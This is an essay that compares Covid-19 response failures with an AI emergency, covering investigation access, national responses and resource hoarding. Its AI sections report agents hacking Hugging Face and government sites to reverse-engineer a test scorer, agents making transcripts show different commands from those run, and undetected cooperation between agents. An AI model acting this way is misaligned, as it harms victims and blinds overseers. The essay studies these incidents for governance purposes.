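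WHO could not force China to share more information. Its top official in China complained privately of getting information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. In public, WHO praised China's openness, most likely to persuade it to share more data. As a result, other governments heard from WHO that China was being transparent, even though WHO's own staff doubted it.

Britain's central government withheld its "reasonable worst-case scenarios" from local responders for fear of leaks to the media, according to *Picking up the pieces* (Jörden, 2024). These scenarios projected infections, hospital admissions and deaths, and local officials had to plan mortuaries without them. One chief constable asked, "How many body bags do we need to order?" Some responders searched Google for figures or built their own models.

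Officials would have a better reason for secrecy in an AI emergency than they had during Covid-19. If they tell every hospital exactly which software weakness an agent is exploiting, other attackers may learn of it too. But hospitals need those details to protect themselves.

### How the virus spread

The dispute over airborne transmission lasted much longer, although no government was hiding the answer. On 28 March 2020 WHO declared on Twitter that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" and labelled the statement a fact. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground.

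There was already evidence against such a firm denial. On 10 March a choir in Washington State had rehearsed for two and a half hours. One of the 61 people present had symptoms, and 52 others later had confirmed or probable Covid-19. Droplets alone were very unlikely to have reached so many people, but the singers had also shared snacks and stacked chairs together, so health officials could not determine a single route of transmission.

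In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO then accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It described this more clearly in April 2021 but did not plainly use the word "airborne" until that December, nearly 21 months after the denial.

An old error contributed to the delay. Infection-control guidance treated particles larger than five micrometres as droplets that fall within a metre or two, but aerosol physicists knew that much larger particles can stay in the air. The figure probably came from tuberculosis research, where it described particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Many infection-control specialists also demanded stronger proof of airborne spread than they had ever had for droplet spread. Accepting airborne spread would have been awkward, because hospitals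 were short of the masks that filter fine particles.

In March 2020, WHO denied that Covid-19 was airborne, when it could accurately have said "We don't know yet." This encouraged schools and offices to spend money on disinfectant and plastic screens rather than on better ventilation. WHO didn't publish its roadmap for indoor ventilation until March 2021. The delay probably caused many infections, but nobody has a reliable count.

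Specialists could disagree in the same way about an AI incident. A network engineer and a researcher who studies model behaviour may read the same log and see different problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders had the records but missed that the company's agents were cooperating. Officials could reduce this risk by having both kinds of specialist examine the evidence, and by saying how confident they are when they announce a cause.

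### Where the virus came from

Investigators studying the origin of Covid-19 lacked evidence that had been lost or withheld. Chinese authorities closed the Huanan market in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and disinfected it. The live wild animals were gone before scientists could test them, and no later inquiry could recover that evidence. An international team did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, and Chinese officials refused to give it the raw data on 174 early cases.

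WHO later set up a standing group of scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In June 2025, SAGO reported that most available evidence pointed to spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed records of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Other governments had not shared the intelligence reports that WHO requested either. SAGO's members were also divided. One resigned, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

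The dispute over the virus's origin probably caused few deaths in 2020, because doctors treated patients the same way wherever the virus came from. It has hindered prevention, since governments still can't agree whether animal markets or laboratories need more urgent attention. In an AI incident, the immediate remedy may depend on the cause, because shutting down the developer's model does not stop a stolen copy.

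### Who holds the evidence in an AI incident

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it has the model, the monitoring alerts and the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. The victim of an agent's attack has only its own network logs, which is why Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it. With an open-weight model, whoever ran the copy may be the person best placed to have records, but that person may have kept none or may be the attacker.

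Transcripts give AI investigators an advantage over epidemiologists, who have no such record of how one person infected another. But the developer controls the transcripts and may face a lawsuit over what they contain. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders read some of the transcripts.

### Six days at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe what they could establish about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed the attack. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice when they raised questions about the data. Their 91-page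 report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The investigation corrected early accounts, which said that the agents had broken in to steal answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers but expected an automatic scorer to reject those answers as cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

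The limits of the investigation were considerable:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts covered only the last week of it. The investigators answered seven agreed questions. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern.
- **Selection of records.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, and later a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
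- **Access to the model.** A research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the investigators could not test how it behaved.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether important material was missing.

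The records were not fully reliable. Automatic resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found clear evidence that agents had done this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small tests aimed at fooling the scorer, not human readers, but they could not rule out subtler ones. In a pandemic, officials may falsify records, but in an AI incident the agents under investigation can do so too.

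Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second check by another copy of the model suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh.

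Cotra said the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Another company's model could have provided a cross-check, though OpenAI might have hesitated to show its secrets to a competitor's system.

METR took no payment. OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but the investigators used this for the analysis. The need for future access created a subtler pressure. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their findings.

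Critics argued that OpenAI had chosen too small a team and too narrow a question. The period reviewed left out other occasions when agents had compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, including what happened after 13 July. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the same people next time.

The objection to the scope is more serious. The report gives good evidence of what the agents did that week, but a government can't use it to judge whether OpenAI responded competently. OpenAI did let the investigators in without being compelled to, and it twice gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Outsiders began work within eight days of disclosure and corrected the public account within five weeks, whereas WHO's origin team waited a year to enter Wuhan and left without the raw data. Voluntary access was an improvement, but the next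 company can refuse to grant it.

### The outages of November 2026

Finding the cause is harder when nobody knows whether there was an AI incident. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 13 November, a fault in the aviation authority's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest stop in 25 years. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations, which ranged from a software bug at JPMorgan Chase to a faulty internal update at Apple.

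The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or malicious. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, also concluded that they were not attacks. That is probably right, but the companies held most of the evidence and outsiders had little to check their statements against. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reported that some people began panic buying before they had an explanation.

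Even AI's involvement was hard to establish. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage and eventually traced the problem to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer. The NSA said its network had failed during routine maintenance. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked that failure to urgent repairs after AI had helped find weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. If Clayton was right, AI contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage without attacking anything.

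Soon afterwards, on 24 November, the press also reported a real attack, a breach of an unclassified CIA system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues could not establish who was responsible. If the breach had become public a week earlier, many people would presumably have taken it as proof that the outages were connected.

In an AI emergency, officials might have only hours to work out whether incidents in several places are a coincidence or the work of a single agent. If they guess wrong, they may shut down a harmless model that hospitals depend on, or leave a dangerous one running. A shared technical team could at least compare the victims' logs for the same stolen credentials, addresses or commands. A match would be strong evidence that the incidents were linked, though the lack of one wouldn't prove that they were unrelated.

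### Who could investigate

Developers have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies before anything goes wrong. These embedded assessors can examine staff decisions and monitoring as well as the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

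In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access similar to an employee's for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and can publish without a company veto. Anthropic can still redact material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

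That may be enough in an emergency. A minister needs someone outside the company to confirm whether the model is still running and whether the logs are complete, but doesn't need to know how the company trained the model.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the access OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors and the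 fact that OpenAI had accepted them voluntarily.

An incident can begin between assessors' short visits, so GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. The escalation route matters most in an emergency, because an assessor who sees agents leaving their test environment at midnight needs permission to call a government officer immediately, without negotiating redactions first.

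Air-accident investigators have powers that embedded assessors lack. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records and take custody of the flight recorders. The airline and manufacturer provide experts, because the board cannot know every aircraft as well as its makers do, but the board writes the analysis.

| Arrangement | Access to evidence | Power of the organisation under investigation |
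|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, August 2026 | Records that OpenAI supplied | Could refuse access and redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Can redact but not veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed topics and records | Can redact and ask for delays |
| NTSB after an air accident | Records and wreckage, by law | Can submit its own views but not edit the findings |
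| WHO under the Independent Panel's proposal | Outbreak sites at short notice | Could not withhold consent |

The main weakness of the August investigation was that the developer controlled its scope. An AI equivalent of the NTSB would remove that control, though it would probably still need the developer's engineers to interpret the records. It would be too slow to direct an emergency response, since air-accident investigators normally publish preliminary facts within about a month and take a year or more to settle the cause. Its staff would have to advise the government during the incident and publish the full report later.

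Investigators depend on evidence surviving. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight, and the NTSB could not recover the cockpit recording because the device kept only the last two hours and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the incident. Logs of AI agents need protection from routine deletion and from the agents themselves. METR recommended in October that companies treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. A company could continuously copy its logs to a separate system that agents cannot reach and staff cannot alter without detection.

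The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would be long enough for the Australian breach, which OpenAI found after 55 days. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it might not cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. A preservation duty should also cover the model. OpenAI had good reason to lock away the model behind the attack, but investigators need a secure way to run experiments on it.

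The Independent Panel proposed in 2021 that WHO should be able to investigate outbreaks at short notice and publish what it learned without a government's prior approval. With such powers, WHO might have published the genome a week earlier and saved some of the evidence at the Huanan market. The powers would have helped less with the dispute over airborne spread, because WHO itself was mistaken about it. When states amended the health treaty in 2024, they did not give WHO the right to enter a country to investigate an outbreak.

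A national government could more easily impose the same rule on its own developers, since it can already license, fine and search companies. But it has no such power over a developer abroad, and would have to ask another government for the logs, as WHO had to ask China.

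## Why did countries act separately, and would they do so over AI?

A government that can't get another country's help can still act alone, and in early 2020 nearly every government did. When WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, it advised against restricting travel or trade. Within three days, the United States and Australia had barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 27 February, 38 countries had told WHO about measures that significantly interfered with international traffic. By the end of March, 93% of the world's population lived in countries that restricted entry for people who were neither citizens nor residents, according to the Pew Research Center's *More than nine-in-ten people worldwide live in countries with travel restrictions amid COVID-19* (2020).

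### A weak duty to explain

Article 43 of the health treaty lets a government take stricter measures than WHO advises if they are necessary and based on evidence. A government that refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours must explain why within 48 hours. Governments should also review any stricter measure within three months, and an affected state can ask for consultations, but nothing obliges the government to change the measure.

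*Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak* (Habibi et al., 2020) argued that many early travel bans broke this article. A breach is hard to prove, though, because the article lets each state choose how much protection it wants. A government that aims for zero cases can justify almost any closure.

WHO opposed travel bans partly because they punish the country that reports an outbreak. South Africa's government complained of this in November 2021, when Britain and other countries stopped flights from South Africa within days of its scientists announcing the Omicron variant. But a minister who closes a border looks decisive, and much of the harm falls on people who can't vote in the minister's country. Article 43 of the International Health Regulations did little to change that incentive.

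### Closures between neighbours

In the spring of 2020, more than half of the 26 countries in Europe's Schengen area brought back checks at their shared borders, where they had abolished routine checks. Germany restricted crossings from five neighbours on 16 March. Lorries queued for tens of kilometres at the Polish border. A week after Germany's restrictions, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked governments to open "green lanes" that a lorry could cross in 15 minutes. In *Free movement in the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the European Court of Auditors (2022) found that governments had not given enough evidence that their checks were proportionate or a last resort.

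Rules also differed within countries. Between March and May 2020, 42 US states and territories issued mandatory stay-at-home orders, which covered 73% of counties, according to Moreland and colleagues' *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders and Changes in Population Movement* (2020). South Dakota never issued one. Georgia let gyms and hair salons reopen on 24 April, while California's order was still in force.

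The UK's four governments locked down together in March 2020 but later acted separately. On 10 May Boris Johnson told people in England to "stay alert", while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the message "stay at home". Wales began a 17-day lockdown on 23 October. England began its own on 5 November, four days before the Welsh one ended.

### What separate action achieved

Travel limits delayed the spread of Covid-19, but the delay helped little unless governments used it. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) simulated the epidemic using data on travel between cities and countries. It estimated that the travel ban in Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days. The ban had more effect abroad, where it cut imported cases by nearly 80% until mid-February. Cutting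 travel to and from mainland China by 90% only modestly affected the later course of the epidemic, unless countries also reduced transmission at home by half or more.

A ban on travel from one country also fails if the virus arrives from another. The United States restricted entry from China in early February but from most of Europe only in mid-March. *Introductions and early spread of SARS-CoV-2 in the New York City area* (Gonzalez-Reiche and colleagues, 2020) compared virus genomes and found that the city's outbreak came mainly from Europe and other parts of the United States.

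*A global panel database of pandemic policies* (Hale et al., 2021) describes the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which gives the broadest view of how far governments differed. Its stringency index is the average of nine scores from 0 to 100, for measures such as school closures, stay-at-home rules and travel controls. To score a measure, researchers take the level in force, subtract half a level if the rule covers only part of the country, and express the result as a percentage of the highest possible level. Closing some types of school is level 2 of 3, so it scores 67 if the closure is nationwide and 50 if it is limited to one region.

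The index measures how strict the rules were, not whether people obeyed them. A country's score reflects its strictest region, which hides differences between US states, so the team also tracked the states and the UK's nations separately.

The tracker shows that most governments tightened their rules in the same few weeks of March, although their outbreaks were at different stages. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu et al., 2020) found that governments in wealthy countries tended to follow what others had already done. They did this without having agreed to act together. If one government blocked an AI model, others might do the same within days, even without evidence of their own.

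Coordination would probably have made the restrictions shorter. *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai et al., 2020) modelled what would happen if European countries lifted their measures at different times. In the model, the epidemic could return up to five weeks earlier if well-connected countries stopped too soon. Synchronising lockdowns would have halved the number of lockdown periods needed to end transmission across the continent. That reduction assumes perfect coordination, so the real benefit would have been smaller.

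### The case for acting alone

Taiwan and New Zealand closed their borders against WHO's advice, and both had very few deaths in 2020. If every country had waited for agreement, all would have moved only as fast as the WHO committee that split in January. Acting separately also makes it less likely that every country makes the same mistake. In March 2020, Japan was telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, while WHO was denying that the virus was airborne.

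When places act differently, researchers can also compare them to learn what works. The German city of Jena made masks compulsory in shops and on public transport in early April 2020, before most of the country. *Face masks considerably reduce COVID-19 cases in Germany* (Mitze et al., 2020) compared places that introduced the rule at different times and concluded that masks cut the daily growth rate of reported infections by around 47%. This comparison would have been impossible if all of Germany had acted on the same day.

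Acting alone harms others when it puts them at risk or holds up something they need. New Zealand's border closure separated families, but it did not spread the virus to anyone. By contrast, in August 2020 South Dakota allowed a motorcycle rally that drew about 460,000 people. Neighboring Minnesota had stricter rules but no say over the rally, and *COVID-19 Outbreak Associated with a 10-Day Motorcycle Rally in a Neighboring State* (Firestone et al., 2020) traced 86 of the state's cases to it.

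### Four reactions to the same agents

After the incidents of summer 2026, governments again acted separately. The United States chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out much of the computing power that AI companies use, did not sign.

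The Accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now promised:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

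The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The administration also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework behind it. While the framework is secret, other governments can't tell what the US government would learn in an emergency, or whether it would share that information.

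The United States was also a victim. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. The federal government did not impose binding rules in response, but California, which was already investigating OpenAI, later sued the company. As in 2020, a state and the federal government responded differently to the same danger.

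The European Union already had an AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic first voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

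Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

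The AI Act exempts research, so these powers may not cover the incidents that prompted the requests. Some people familiar with the matter think the companies could still have failed to assess their risks properly, but lawyers doubt that the law covers that. The AI Office is also small. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

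Australia had no such law. Its official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed for an unfamiliar incident like this. Officials were unsure whether the breach was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

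Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. He promised a regulator that could impose large fines, and a duty to report serious incidents quickly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. It created no new duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*).

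Britain's AI Security Institute had run one of the tests that went wrong, so it investigated the incident itself. It can test models in depth because developers agree to let it.

| Government | Response by early December 2026 | What it could compel | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary accord with six companies | Nothing under the accord, but prosecutors and courts can demand records | Developers based there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta |
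| European Union | Formal requests for information, with investigations planned | Information, access to models and fines | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, except perhaps for research |
| Australia | Official review and a promised law | No AI incident reports yet | Mainly companies with staff or business in Australia, once the law exists |
| United Kingdom | Technical investigation by its AI Security Institute | No AI incident reports | Developers cooperate by agreement |

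Most of these differences don't harm other countries. A strict Australian reporting law wouldn't make an American hospital less safe, and OpenAI could send the same report to both governments. Separate action may even have helped. OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on US government sites two days after Albanese announced the Australian breach. The timing doesn't prove a causal link, but a company that has had to explain itself to one government has less reason to withhold information from another.

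Lax rules in one country can harm others, just as the rally in South Dakota harmed other states. A developer could move risky tests to a country that doesn't require monitoring, and an agent that escaped there could reach computers anywhere. Governments can also do harm by making conflicting demands. One might order a company to delete a dangerous model while another orders it to keep the model as evidence.

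### Why the powers don't match the danger

In 2020 every government could close its border on its own, but very few could stop the AI model in an AI emergency. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) found in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that only about 30 countries had cloud data centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. Even fewer have a frontier developer, while users and potential victims are everywhere. The countries able to act would also lose the most economically from a shutdown, and much of the harm they prevented might be abroad.

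Australia's advisers seem to have noticed this. The rapid review recommended encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in the country "to maximise leverage" over them. A parliamentary committee went further and proposed letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would work only if developers want to train there enough to accept the condition.

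A binding international agreement could fill the gap, but governments disagree about whether they want one. In February 2026 the United States rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called for global standards (The Queenslander, *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack*, 2026). Members of the G20, the group of large economies, have since found some common ground in principles that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies. The principles are not binding, and Australia, a G20 member, still plans to create an agency.

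The causes of the separate responses in 2020 are also present in AI. Governments still answer to their own voters, and AI has no equivalent even of Article 43, which places a weak duty on governments to explain their measures. Of the four Covid failures, separate action is the safest to predict for AI. Governments could at least protect their own territory in the pandemic, but in an AI emergency most could issue orders that had little effect, while the one or two able to stop the model might see no reason to hurry.

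### A shutdown ordered from abroad

Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre in Virginia starts hacking into the computer systems of Australian hospitals. Its developer is in California. The Australian government orders the developer to shut the model down.

The company could comply by refusing all requests from Australia. OpenAI did this in Italy in 2023, after the country's privacy regulator objected to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered, while people turned to tools that hide a user's location. Blocking Australia would not stop the agent, which is not a customer there and would carry on from Virginia. But the hospitals under attack would lose a model that they might be using to defend themselves.

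Australia could instead tell its internet providers to block traffic from the data centre. That might stop the attack for a while, but it would also cut off other services in the same building. The agent could get around the block by routing its traffic through a computer it had already broken into elsewhere.

So Australia needs the company to stop the agent at its source, but Australian courts might not order it to. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator told the social media company X to remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the video from users in Australia but refused to remove it worldwide. A federal judge declined to extend a temporary order for worldwide removal, partly because it would have controlled what a foreign company showed people in other countries. The regulator then dropped the case. A judge might be more willing to issue an order if hospitals were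 under attack, but it would still be hard to enforce in California.

Asking the US government through the usual channels could take far too long. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that formal foreign requests for evidence took about ten months on average. A newer agreement lets Australian authorities demand some data directly from American companies in serious criminal cases, but it doesn't cover shutdowns. In November, Australia's cyber security minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw to about 10 hours, as Stanciuc reported.

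Calling the developer would be fastest. In July, OpenAI began stopping its evaluations less than six hours after an alert. But the company would first have to believe the Australians, and its own logs might not yet show an attack. If the agent worked as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face, it would perform about 1,900 actions during a 12-hour argument. The US government might also object if American hospitals relied on the same model, leaving the company with conflicting demands.

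A narrower request would avoid much of this conflict. Australia could ask the company to stop the agent's run and cut its outgoing connections, while the model stayed available to everyone else. The company could do that within minutes, with little disruption, and restart the run later if the Australians turned out to be wrong. This would be easier still if the two governments and the company had agreed beforehand who could make such a request and what evidence they needed.

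This works only when one company controls the model. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek said it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Even if DeepSeek had fully complied, its open-weight models would have remained available in Italy. If the agent attacking Australian hospitals used such a model, the Australian government would have to find out who was running it, and then repeat the request for every copy in every country.

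## What would governments keep for themselves in an AI emergency?

Hospitals under attack by an AI agent would need patches, expert help and probably a strong AI model of their own to find the weaknesses the agent was using. Most countries would have to get some of this from abroad, from governments and companies that might be facing the same attack. In 2020 and 2021, most governments that had Covid-19 supplies other countries needed served their own populations first.

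### From masks to vaccines

France requisitioned its masks on 3 March 2020, and Germany banned most exports of protective equipment the next day. German customs officers held up a lorry carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland. Italy, which had Europe's worst outbreak, asked other EU countries for protective equipment and at first got none. In mid-March the EU began to require permission to export such equipment outside the bloc, and its members then lifted their bans on exports to one another. By late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories limiting exports because of the pandemic, mostly of medical supplies.

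Governments began competing for Covid-19 vaccines during the trials, before there were any doses to export. They signed contracts with manufacturers and paid part of the price in advance. The companies used the money to expand production, and the governments got earlier access to doses. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so the richest governments ordered several. When most of them worked, those governments had far more doses on order than they needed. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population about five times over. Rich countries had also bought most of the vaccine supply in the 2009 flu pandemic.

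Export limits followed when production fell short. In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the EU that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned, and within days the EU required manufacturers to get permission before exporting vaccines. In March, Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. By late March the EU had approved 380 requests and turned down one. The United States relied less on formal bans. It gave its own orders legal priority, including orders for materials that foreign vaccine makers also needed.

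India's export restrictions did more damage because the Serum Institute of India was the main early supplier to COVAX, an international scheme for buying vaccines jointly and sharing them. When infections surged in March 2021, the government halted most vaccine exports, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, roughly enough for 20% of the population of each participating country, but it did not ship its billionth dose until mid-January 2022. Rich countries could join the scheme and still sign their own contracts, so they competed with it for the same doses. COVAX also raised much of its money after they had placed their orders. Even so, many countries had no better source. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of how fair the early vaccination campaigns were, cites a count of 625 million doses delivered to WHO's African region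 by June 2022, 66% of them through COVAX.

The same study criticises the 20% target as too low, because earlier research had estimated that controlling the virus required at least 40% to 50% vaccination coverage. The criticism is a little harsh, since COVAX meant the first doses for health workers and the people most likely to die, and it missed even the 20% target.

### What unequal supply cost

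The best-known estimate of how many deaths Covid vaccines prevented comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted a model of transmission and vaccination to deaths in 185 countries and territories, once using officially reported Covid deaths and once using excess deaths, the number above what would be normal for the period. They then reran the model with different levels of vaccination. Using excess deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year.

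About 157,000 more people would have survived if every country had reached COVAX's 20% vaccination target by the end of 2021, and about 599,000 more if every country had reached WHO's 40% target. In low-income countries, reaching 40% would have more than doubled the deaths that vaccines prevented.

Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) tested a larger change in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*. By the end of 2021, some countries had vaccinated more than 90% of adults and others less than 2%. The researchers used a model with separate age groups, matched to data from 152 countries, to see what would have happened if doses had been shared by need instead of wealth. They estimated that full sharing would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths in 2021, or as many as 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept their other restrictions for longer to make up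 for having fewer doses.

The two estimates are compatible because they are based on different scenarios. Watson and colleagues modelled higher vaccination in the countries that had missed a target, whereas Moore and colleagues modelled redistributing the whole supply. Both models depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved, and many of the poorest countries kept such incomplete death records that researchers had to estimate excess deaths too. The models also assume that countries could have used the extra doses. In April 2021 the Democratic Republic of Congo gave back 1.3 million of its 1.7 million COVAX doses because it could not use them before they expired. Unequal supply probably caused at least several hundred thousand deaths, but ending export limits alone would not have prevented all of them.

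### The case for national priority

A government answers to its voters and taxpayers, most of whom would expect it to protect them first. Advance purchases of vaccines also increased the supply for everyone, because manufacturers used the money to build factories before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Some governments would presumably have paid less if they had promised to give most of the doses away.

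These arguments justify a government in serving its own people first, but only up to a limit. In 2021 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed that a government may keep vaccine doses until the danger at home has fallen to roughly that of a flu season, and should then release the rest. By that standard, a country could vaccinate its own elderly people first but could not reserve doses for healthy young adults while nurses abroad had none.

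Self-interest can also favour sharing. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, modelled vaccination and travel between countries, so that an outbreak in one country could return to another. Moore and colleagues also looked at the emergence of new variants. The selfish case for sharing is probably stronger for AI, because an agent can use a poorly defended computer in any country to attack a well-defended one elsewhere without anyone travelling.

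### What would be scarce

Governments would have less reason to hoard some of what they need in an AI emergency than they had to hoard vaccines, because a country can share software and still have it, while a vaccine dose can be used only once.

| What defenders need | Can it be copied? | Why a government might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| A finished patch | Yes, at almost no cost | To protect its own systems before attackers study the patch |
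| Knowledge of an unpatched flaw | Yes | Attackers could use it, and so could its own spies |
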